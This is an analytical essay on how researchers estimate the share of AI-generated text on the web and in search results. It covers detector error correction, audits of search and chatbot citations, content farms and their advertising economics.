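A detector usually returns a score, and the researcher decides how high it must be for a page to count. Bestvater and colleagues used Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, a cutoff they chose to bring the results close to those of Pangram's commercial product. This cutoff is low enough to include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then edited. Graphite used a stricter rule for two of its three detectors, counting an article only if its AI-written and AI-assisted parts outweighed the human part.

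When a text mixes human and AI writing, there is no natural cutoff for counting it as generated. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a report on Graphite's study, points out that people may use AI for outlining, drafting, rewriting or editing. One food writer might test a soup for a week and ask a chatbot to tidy up the method, while another might ask for a hundred recipes and change a few ingredients by hand. Only the second obviously adds to dilution, since the tested recipe would have existed anyway. But a detector works from the wording, so it could easily give the tested recipe the higher AI score.

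The choice of detector can therefore determine what counts as generated content. Visokay and colleagues tried two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, on texts that people had written together with a language model, in which the model had typically produced about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. On fully generated English text, the two performed about equally well, at 72% and 73%.

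A looser threshold also flags more human writing as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of Pangram and a similar product, GPTZero, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts.

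He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted only whole sites that consist mostly of generated prose with little human input. They scored 15 pages per site and classified the site by the spread of its scores. In a test on 328 sites whose human-written text an AI model had only polished, the method classified at most three as generated. By this definition, 20.9% of the sites that first appeared in their Common Crawl sample in early 2026 were generated, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

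### How detectors work and how often they err

Some detectors, including Pangram's, are trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Binoculars needs no such training and instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing, but human writing that is also predictable can be misclassified. He and Govindan found that their system classified a site hosting the Bible as generated, because the Bible appears so often in language models' training data that it is very predictable to them.

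Sensitivity is the share of generated items a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-made items it flags. Researchers usually measure the false-positive rate on text from before ChatGPT, when nearly everything on the web was human-written. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, and it flagged two of them. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports one false positive in 5,000 human-written abstracts.

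Graphite found a much higher false positive rate for Pangram, 1.8%, on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT. The articles, rather than the detector, may explain the difference. Common Crawl collected them in March 2026, so a publisher could have rewritten an article with a chatbot and kept its original date. Pangram may therefore have been right to flag some of them. The pages that Visokay and colleagues used can't have this problem, because the saved copies themselves were old.

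A detector's low false-positive rate on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it would flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because of site templates more than the writing. Mixed-language pages make up a quarter of their count, so without a correction this error alone would add about six percentage points to the total.

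Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows which pages on the real web are generated. Researchers have to generate their own test texts, which may be easier to spot than what people publish. For instance, Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each from short summaries, and its three detectors missed between 0.1% and 2% of them on average. It did not test articles that a person had edited afterwards.

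### Correcting the count

If $p$ is the true generated share, a detector flags some generated pages and some human ones:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity}\times p + \text{false-positive rate}\times(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the usual correction, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen adjustment:

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

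Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 35% of the past year's uploads to the invented recipe site. The true share is (0.35 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 38%, which matches the thousand thin pages among 2,600. The correction raises the figure here because the generated pages the detector misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags.

The same errors matter in a different way when the flagged share is low. Suppose the detector flagged only 3% of the uploads.

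| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True share if 35% flagged | True share if 3% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 38% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 2% | 37.5% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 1% | 49% | 2.9% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% halves the low estimate but hardly changes the high one. Of the 3% of pages flagged, about a third are human-written at a 1% rate and about two thirds at a 2% rate. When a large share of pages is generated, sensitivity matters most. If Graphite's detectors caught only 80% of the AI articles people actually publish, its estimate would rise from half to about 62%.

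A small test can't show which row of the table applies. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. By a statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on $n$ such texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to about $3/n$, or 1.5% here. With 90% sensitivity, a flagged share of 3% could therefore correspond to a true share of anywhere from 1.7% to 3.3%.

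False positives affect published figures too. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 0.76% of .gov pages in early 2026, but also on 0.41% of them in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Those percentages amount to about five pages in 2026 and two in 2021, so they are compatible with a real increase or with none. The .com figure rose from 1.1% to 9.4%, an increase that false positives can't explain.

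Visokay and colleagues built the correction into a statistical model that estimates error rates and generated shares together, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the intervals around the shares. Their 24% estimate has an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which is probably too narrow. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in their tests, and those tests covered few languages and only models from around 2023. Their 17% estimate for pages without English comes from dividing by that 36%. If the real sensitivity were 50%, the estimate would be about 12%, well below their interval of 15.4% to 18.4%.

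They also planned to use Binoculars as a second, independent detector on English pages. But according to their fitted model, it flagged AI text on real web pages barely more often than human text, so the results depend almost entirely on Open Pangram.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Pool | Stock or flow | What counts | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in Common Crawl, July 2026 | Stock | Score of 0.2 or more | Open Pangram | 10% |
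| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, with dates after ChatGPT's release | Roughly flow | Score of 0.2 or more | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, one page each, mid-2025 | Flow | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Flow | Mostly AI | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% |
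| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with 500 or more characters, August 2026 | Stock | AI-generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose, early 2026 | Flow | Whole site mostly AI | Binoculars | 21% |

The estimates differ mostly because some count all existing pages while others count only new ones, and because they cover different kinds of page. The two 35% figures agree partly by chance, since one is from mid-2025 and counts each site once, while the other is from a year later and covers only pages with dates.

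The gap between Pew Research Center's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages is harder to explain, since they used the same archive and detector a month later. Part of the gap comes from which pages were counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up 42% of Common Crawl's captures, and Pew describes no such filter. If Pew's 10% counted all those pages as human, removing them would raise it to about 17%, and correcting for a sensitivity of 72% would raise it to roughly 22%. Visokay and colleagues' figure falls to about 28% if it includes pages that mix English with another language. The remaining gap is probably related to the detection cutoffs. Bestvater and colleagues' cutoff at Pew flagged about 1% of old pages, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues', so it was probably stricter and missed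 more generated pages.

Studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite's estimate of the generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. If half of all new pages were generated and that share stayed constant, the generated share of all existing pages would rise towards half, more slowly each year. But Visokay and colleagues find that it is rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both could be right if the growth is now on pages other than articles, or if site owners are replacing their old text. He and Govindan compared dated pages from before and after ChatGPT on 34,172 sites. The newer pages scored clearly more machine-like on 14% of the sites, compared with about 1% when the dates were shuffled at random.

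### Estimating a share without judging single texts

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences was AI-written. They did not classify individual reviews because they considered detectors too unstable. Instead, they gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive and had it write a set of reviews. They then compared word frequencies in those reviews and in human ones, tested the method on mixtures whose AI share they knew, and applied it to the real reviews.

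Suppose, for example, that the word "pivotal" occurs in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of generated ones. If it occurs in 2% of the sentences in a large collection, a quarter of the sentences are generated, because (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. This is the same correction formula, with the word acting as a very poor detector that has 5% sensitivity. The word is too weak as evidence to show that a particular writer used a model, but with 100,000 sentences the estimate would be accurate to about two percentage points either way.

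With many words, the method looks for the share $\alpha$ that makes the observed sentences most likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr)$$

$P(x_i)$ is the probability of sentence $i$ in human writing, $Q(x_i)$ is its probability in generated writing, and $\alpha$ is the generated share.

Later researchers have used the method mostly on scientific writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) adapts it to academic papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies it to both papers and peer reviews, using word frequencies from computer science abstracts, which may not match how reviewers write. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses it to estimate the generated fraction of a single paper, which has far fewer sentences to average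 over.

The method assumes that people still write as they did in the reference texts, and that assumption can fail badly. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the method to computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2020 to 2022. It wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers to AI, compared with 1.9% of other papers, while Pangram flagged none. They used these false positives to correct the later estimates. For 2025, the corrected method gives 28% for review papers and 19% for the rest, and Pangram gives 43% and 23%. Both methods find more AI text in review papers, but the gap is about 9 percentage points with the corrected method and about 20 with Pangram.

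*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) describes a better safeguard. The researchers built separate reference frequencies for each combination of country and field, and ran the method on 2021 publications as a placebo test, where the result should be near zero.

Vocabulary also quickly becomes outdated as a sign of AI text. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "testament". Their frequency on recent pages more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2024 but has hardly changed since, even though the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Em dashes, meanwhile, became about twice as common. Newer models may write differently, and people may have started to avoid these words or to copy them.

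### Detectors that go out of date

Detectors trained on examples can fail on text from models that didn't exist when they were trained. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Pangram's detector labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human shortly after the model's release in March 2026. A later version of the detector did much better. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports the same problem with mathematical writing by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of their passages as AI or mixed, and only 11% of the proofs by GPT-6 Astra. The researchers' own text detector caught 27% of those proofs. It caught 65% after they retrained it with passages from the two models, which made up about 1.5% of its training data.

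Detection rates also vary by subject. According to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Pangram missed 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. A comparison between fields that ignored this difference would underestimate the amount of AI text in medicine. The miss rate also varied strongly with the version of the model that did the rewriting.

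Detectors that don't learn from examples also become outdated. In September 2026, He and Govindan created 67 sites with a commercial AI site builder. Their Binoculars system had worked well on the same builder's sites in 2025, but it detected none of the new ones. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their counts as lower bounds, and suspect that newer models explain a dip in the measured share of generated sites from the second half of 2025.

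An ageing detector can make generated content appear to decline when it hasn't. If the generated share of new uploads to the invented site stays at 38% while the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the flagged share falls from 35% to about 24%. Researchers can check for this by generating test texts with each new model and rechecking older samples with an updated detector. Graphite's plateau doesn't look like this kind of error, since its detectors caught nearly all the test articles from models released up to early 2026, though those tests were easy.

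The newest results are more encouraging. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 flagged 96.7% of fully generated documents and no human ones. It also finds that general-purpose models can act as detectors, and that the more capable they are, the better they do it. Catching up with new models may therefore get easier, but there will probably still be a gap after each release. (Working out which company's model wrote a text is a separate problem, and it matters for attributing losses.)

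### The interests of detector firms

Companies that sell AI detectors benefit when people believe that the web is full of AI text and that their products can find it. Pangram gave research credits to Visokay and colleagues and a grant to Dolezal and colleagues, and all three detection firms let Graphite use their products for its study. Graphite also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on how to get traffic from search engines and chatbots. Visokay and colleagues state that Pangram didn't direct their research decisions. Dolezal and colleagues applied for their grant only after they had compared four detectors and picked Pangram's, but that comparison used just twenty human and twenty AI texts for each range of text lengths.

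There is little sign that this interest has inflated the counts by causing human writing to be flagged as AI-generated, since tests on old text keep finding very few such errors. It could have more effect on which thresholds are chosen and which results firms publicize. Switching detectors can also change a headline without any dishonesty. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, from October 2025, relied on a single detector with a 4.2% false-positive rate. Graphite's newer study averages three detectors and produces estimates 3.3 points lower on average, enough to change "more" to "as many" in the headline.

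Comparing two detectors is a weaker check when the same developer made both. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the commercial Pangram 3.3 and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. Both label the vast majority of pages as human, so they would agree on most pages by chance. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.61 out of 1. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 tends to miss the same AI texts as Open Pangram, so they left Pangram 4 out of their model to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

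### Six feared effects

Dolezal and colleagues also asked whether the growth in AI text has changed the web in the ways people fear. They surveyed 853 American adults about six possible effects, and a majority agreed with each one. They then chose a measurable signal for each effect, calculated it for 33 monthly samples of newly archived pages, and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text.

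| Feared effect | Adults who agreed | Signal | Correlation with AI share | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | 61% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| More falsehoods | 75% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Artificial cheerfulness | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Fewer links to sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
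| Longer, emptier text | 61% | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 | No |
| One uniform style | 83% | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | No |

Both positive results would be too strong to be flukes of running six tests if the months were independent, but they aren't. The AI share rose fairly steadily from 2022 to 2025, so anything else that rose over those years would correlate with it, including a change in the kinds of sites the Internet Archive collects. If the archive added more business sites each month, the sample would become more cheerful and repetitive whether people or AI wrote the pages.

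Comparing AI pages with other pages in the same samples gives limited evidence of AI's effect. Pages that the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning and scored about twice as high for positive tone. However, sites that use AI may be more likely to sell things, and sales pages have a positive tone anyway. Similarity was also very low in both groups, at 0.070 and 0.053, where identical pages score 1. Even if AI text does cause the difference, the average could have risen only because AI pages became a larger share of the samples, without any change in the other pages.

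The four negative results are weak evidence too. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the analysis could easily miss a real but modest drift towards a uniform style. The fact-checking is even weaker evidence, because fifty people checked claims from five articles each, which is fewer than eight articles a month. Failing to find more falsehoods in so few articles doesn't show that there aren't more.

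None of the six signals measures how long a reader searches or what a writer earns, so they are only indirect evidence of dilution. The similarity result is the most relevant, since near-identical pages take readers longer to search through. A stronger test would use difference-in-differences to compare sites whose owners switched to AI text with similar sites whose owners didn't.

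## Measuring what readers see: search results and content farms

The counts from Common Crawl give every page the same weight, however many people read it. But readers see only the pages that a search engine, social feed or chatbot shows them. On the invented recipe site, generated pages make up 38% of the past year's uploads and 17% of all recipes. If generated recipes get only 5% of the views, the average one gets about a quarter as many views as the average recipe by a person, perhaps because the site ranks it low or because cooks recognize the style and skip it.

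That 5% is a share of views, which count only the recipes that cooks opened. Views leave out the recipes cooks glanced at in the list of results and scrolled past, and three such glances could account for the nine seconds that thin pages add to the average search. The site could therefore report that 95% of views go to recipes by people while its users lose 2,500 hours a month. A study of food writers' income can use views, but measuring the effect on searchers' time requires counting the recipes the site shows them.

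On the real web, too, generated text is most common on pages that probably have the fewest readers. Visokay and colleagues found that the two least-linked of their six tiers of domains accounted for 79% of the growth in the AI share between December 2021 and August 2026. Those tiers hold about 70% of the pages counted, on small sites such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. Links are only a rough guide to traffic, though, because a recipe farm with hardly any links could still reach many readers if a search engine or social network promoted it.

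### Five ways to record exposure

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed set of searches | The results a search engine returns, in order | Which results people click, and how many people make each search |
| Test accounts | The feed a platform shows to an account with a chosen age, place and history | The habits of real people, which shape their feeds |
| Panels of consenting users | The pages that real people see and open | People who refuse to take part, and often what happens inside phone apps |
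| Advertising records | The ads that each site requests or shows | Pages without ads, and whether anyone was looking |
| Platforms' own figures | Potentially everything on the platform | Whatever the platform leaves out or defines in its own favour |

Outsiders mostly use the first method, because anyone can type in a list of searches. To get from rankings to visits, they also need to know how popular each search is. According to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), the search-data company Ahrefs estimates a site's traffic roughly like this:

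$$\text{visits} = \sum_k v_k\, c(r_k)$$

Here $v_k$ is the number of searches for phrase $k$, $r_k$ is the site's position in the results for that phrase, and $c(r_k)$ is the share of searchers who click on a result in that position. If 10,000 people a month search for "lentil soup", a page in second place that 15% of them click gets 1,500 visits, and a page in fifteenth place that 0.5% click gets 50. A plain count of results would treat the two pages as equal. The click rates are the weak part of the estimate. People click less when an AI summary appears above the results, so estimates that use older rates will be too high.

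Search results also change quickly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) ran the same Google searches in October 2023 and March 2024, and on average 35.7% of the pages returned for a search in October appeared again in March. A single round of searches can therefore mislead, and two rounds can differ for reasons unrelated to generated content.

Google may also show auditors different results from those it shows everyone else. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has been serving altered result pages to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing some of the tracked sites with social media and forum sites. One tracking company put the altered share at 8% of its pages, and Ahrefs estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. An audit that collected these pages could overstate or understate how much generated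 text Google's users see.

Page requests are a poor measure of readership, because most don't come from people. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026. A recipe content farm with a million requests a month may have far fewer than a million readers.

Platforms could answer most of these questions from their own records. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask them for data, but Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that its January 2026 requests had received no response by the time of writing. Science Feedback had to infer from public signals which accounts earned advertising money, and could do so only for YouTube and Facebook.

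### A year of product-review searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented long audit of search results and still a useful model, although it ended before generated pages were common. It repeated the same 7,392 searches about every two weeks for most of a year, up to September 2023. Each search was for the best product of some kind, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". Publishers of product reviews often earn a commission through affiliate links when a reader clicks through and buys something, which gives them a reason to produce reviews in bulk.

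The researchers ran the searches on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results, and saved the top 20 results each time. For comparison they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages from a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages only by how well their words match the query.

| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | ChatNoir | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 18% | 2.35% |
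| Pages classified as reviews | 54% | 59% | 39% | 7% |

Much of the gap between 29% and 2.35% comes from the searches themselves. People who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviews often contain affiliate links. If every affiliate link were on a review, the share of reviews with such links would be about 54% on Startpage, 71% on Bing, 46% on ChatNoir and 34% in the whole collection. By that rough calculation, Google's results, retrieved through Startpage, were only somewhat more commercial than those of ChatNoir, which nobody tries to manipulate. Bing's were considerably more commercial.

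On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. Bevendorff and colleagues also manually classified the sites that appeared most often, and judged 9% of Startpage's to be spam, compared with 23% of Bing's and 31% of DuckDuckGo's.

They had expected a steady decline, a steady improvement or a back-and-forth struggle, and the results fitted the third best. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a Google update, and affiliate-heavy pages then gradually returned until the next one. At the end of the year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, but the vocabulary in the results had become less varied on all the search engines. The study therefore doesn't give a clear yes to the question in its title.

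The researchers did not measure generated content directly. They ran no AI detector and could say only that the repetitive text might be machine-generated. Affiliate links are also a poor sign of low quality, since the New York Times' Wirecutter, which the researchers classed as an authentic review site, earns money from them. The researchers did not ask searchers whether the reviews had helped.

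### Generated pages in results and AI answers

Later audits run an AI detector on the pages that search engines return. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports Graphite's finding that 14% of the articles ranking in Google were AI-generated, and that these tended to rank lower than human-written ones. Graphite had found that AI wrote about half of new articles, so the result suggests that Google's ranking hides most AI-generated ones.

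However, articles that rank in Google can be many years old, and nearly all articles from before ChatGPT are human-written. If half of the ranking articles dated from before 2023, the 14% would mean that 28% of the newer ones were generated. Google would still be filtering out many generated articles, but far fewer than a comparison of 14% with 50% implies. To settle the question, an auditor would have to compare ranking and non-ranking articles from the same months.

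AI assistants choose their sources differently from search engines, so audits of search results don't cover the sources assistants use. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Google's AI summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The cited domains were more credible on average than those on the results page, which suggests that summaries don't necessarily expose people to worse sources.

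*Synthetic Sources?*, by Allaham and Diakopoulos, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the AI detector Pangram on the pages they cited. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions. Graphite found a similar share, 18%, for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Both studies measure the share of sources, so they don't show how much of an answer relies on the generated ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos also counted each source once, however many answers cited it.

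*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives a much higher figure for ChatGPT alone. A detector classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% when the researchers repeated the questions in June. The sampling error is only about one percentage point, so the rise is probably real. But the share depends heavily on the questions. In January it was 41% for what the researchers call "entity" prompts and 21% for "editorial" prompts. An auditor could roughly double or halve the result by choosing different questions, and there is no public record of what people typically ask ChatGPT.

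A few pages can also get a lot of exposure. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes an NPR test in which ChatGPT answered questions about close US House races. About half of its responses cited at least one article from a network of sites that look like local newspapers. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published just 16 stories, all about one candidate, so a count of pages would not have drawn attention to it. Google's products avoided promoting the sites. The problem in this case is deception more than volume, and the reporting doesn't establish whether AI wrote the stories.

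### Counting content farms

Content farms are easier to count as sites than as pages. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. Its public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), last updated on 17 March, lists the same total. If NewsGuard kept finding new sites at that monthly rate, the total would have reached roughly 5,600 to 7,400 by early December.

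A site must meet four criteria to appear on the tracker:

- AI produces a substantial part of its content.
- There is strong evidence that nobody exercises much oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in the articles.
- An average reader could assume that people wrote it.
- It doesn't clearly disclose that AI did.

Pangram's detector finds the candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts check them and remove false positives. These rules make the count conservative. It covers only news and information sites, which would normally exclude a recipe farm, and it would also normally leave out a farm that honestly labelled its articles. Looser definitions and other methods produce much larger numbers. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages.

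None of these lists shows how many people visit the sites, and the best evidence of that comes from advertising. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September 2026. DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where advertisers' ads appear, supplied the data. It also found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter as a year earlier, with four times the total traffic. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth, so counting sites would have overstated the growth in what people see.

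A page sends an ad request when it has a space to fill with an advertisement, and one visitor can set off many of them. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026), by researchers at DoubleVerify, describes an extreme case, a network of more than 200 sites that they called AutoBait. Its operators had left their prompts and settings visible in the sites' code. The articles were slideshows of up to 56 slides, with up to eight ads on each. A reader who clicked through the longest slideshow, with eight ads on every slide, would trigger at least 448 requests, and more if the ads refreshed, as they did every few seconds. If every slop page worked like that, fewer than two million complete readings could produce 834 million requests a month.

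Improvements in DoubleVerify's detection could also inflate the trend, because requests to slop sites will appear to rise as the company recognizes more of them, even if the sites are unchanged. DoubleVerify also sells a tool for avoiding AI slop, so it benefits commercially from reporting a large increase. A 4.5-fold rise in eight months is too big to dismiss on those grounds, but the 834 million figure is not a count of people.

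The share of advertising money that goes to slop gives a better sense of proportion. TAG (2026), an advertising industry body, and the Association of National Advertisers estimated that slop takes 1.3% to 2.4% of what advertisers spend through automated auctions on the open web. Here "slop" means low-value content that AI mass-produces for money with little human input, so a journalist's article edited with AI doesn't count. The two organisations got the lower figure by assessing pages as they appear on screen, with people checking the flagged ones, and the higher figure by classifying whole domains. Both figures are far below the 24% of pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate contain AI text, partly because slop is defined more narrowly and partly because many pages with AI text have few visitors or no ads.

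The share of spending that went to slop varied widely, from 0.11% for one advertiser to 13.84% for another. The share was effectively zero on well-known publishers' sites, while 3.7% of the ads on unknown domains appeared next to slop. Recipes were among the most common topics, and DoubleVerify's *Serving AI Slop* (2025) had already described rapid growth in generated recipe sites. TAG's estimate leaves out social media, which TAG considers the main and fastest-growing environment for slop.

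### How the farms make money

Content farms can cover their costs with very few readers because their pages are so cheap to make. Nagornov and colleagues calculate from AutoBait's settings that each slide cost four cents, so even the longest slideshow cost less than $2.25. By TAG's figures, advertisers pay $7.08 per thousand verified ad views on slop sites. At that price, 448 ads are worth $3.17, so a single reader who saw them all could bring in enough to cover the whole page. In practice, the site gets only part of what advertisers spend and some ad spaces stay empty, so it might need three or four such readers.

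The usual quality checks don't discourage advertisers from buying space on slop sites. TAG found that ads on these sites were more often visible on screen than ads elsewhere (77.2% against 74.9%) and that a smaller share of their recorded views came from bots or fraud (0.05% against 0.32%). Advertisers also paid slightly more for ads on slop sites. The checks measure whether a person could have seen the ad, not whether they found the page worth visiting.

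Some operators buy visitors through ads, so searches would not turn up their sites. Digiday's *AI 'girlfriend ads' are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (MFA means "made for advertising") describes fake videos of fictional characters that advertise AI services but lead people to pages of paid links, which lead to more such pages. One site drew more than 800,000 visits in a month. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) adds that similar networks sometimes exist to steal personal data and payments.

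The newest source of income is recommendations from AI assistants. Marketers call the practice generative engine optimization, or GEO, after search engine optimization. A company that sells blenders, or an agency working for it, might publish a series of "ten best blenders" articles with its own model at the top, hoping that a chatbot will repeat the list when someone asks. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps one such network, points out that pages written for an assistant don't need human visitors, as older search spam did.

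The methods in the table above almost entirely miss this type of exposure. The article may carry no ads and get no visits, and the blender company earns its money from a sale on another site. Only questioning the assistants repeatedly would reveal it. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) covers an attempt to do this with 106,758 citations, in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. The real share would be higher if some pages hid such ties. The figures come from a company that sells article placements and benefits if clients believe that paid articles reach the assistants' answers.

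### Google's rule against scaled content

In March 2024 Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies, replacing an older rule about automatically generated spam. The new rule forbids publishing many pages that do little for users and exist mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software wrote them. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. A site could publish an AI-written recipe that helps cooks, but publishing a thousand recipes of little use would probably break the rule. A Google spokesperson told Axios that not all content created with AI is spam.

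Google expected the new rule, together with its other ranking changes, to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. In April 2024 it said the reduction had been 45%.

Outsiders can't check that number, because Google didn't publish its definition of low-quality content, the searches it sampled or the level it started from. A 45% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%. The changes also took effect at the same time as a large general ranking update, so even Google would have had trouble isolating the effect of the rule. And if uploaders later doubled their output while Google kept removing the same 45%, readers would face 10% more thin pages than before the rule.

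An outsider could still test whether results improved at all. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that three general updates and two spam updates during its study had no large effect on the average quality of the domains in its results, although the average may hide changes for particular kinds of search. The study rated whole domains, so it would also have missed a respectable magazine adding thousands of generated reviews. A better test would be to repeat Bevendorff and colleagues' searches, whose original pages they archived, and have people rate old and new results without knowing which were which. This would be harder now because Google reportedly serves altered pages to suspected trackers, and the result would still not confirm or refute the 45%.

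### Measuring whether search still works

A search engine could show more generated pages and still serve people well, so researchers need to measure search quality as well as what the results contain.

The most direct measure is the time people take to find a satisfactory answer. On the invented site, the average search went from 60 seconds to 72, and nine of the twelve extra seconds were due to the thin pages. But the average doesn't distinguish cooks who found a recipe from cooks who gave up. Suppose 90 of every 100 searches succeeded before the flood and 75 did afterwards. Successful searches still take 60 seconds, but failed ones now take 108.

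| Per 100 searches | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful searches | 90 | 75 |
| Average time of a successful search | 60 s | 60 s |
| Average time of all searches | 60 s | 72 s |
| Total time per successful search | 67 s | 96 s |

Timing only the successful searches would show no harm. Dividing the total time people spend searching by the number of successes shows a 44% rise, because it includes time spent on failed searches. This measure requires knowing which searches succeeded, and companies infer that from indirect signs. If a cook opens a recipe and doesn't return to the results, the company assumes the search went well, though the cook may have closed the browser in annoyance.

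Abandoned searches, in which the person clicks on nothing, have become especially hard to interpret. They used to suggest that the search had failed, but someone who reads the answer in an AI summary also clicks on nothing. Repeated searches are a slightly better sign of failure. A cook who searches for "lentil soup" and a minute later for "lentil soup real recipe not AI" is clearly unhappy with the results, while one who next searches for "flatbread" has probably found a soup. Researchers have to compare the wording to tell these cases apart, and neither signal shows why a search failed.

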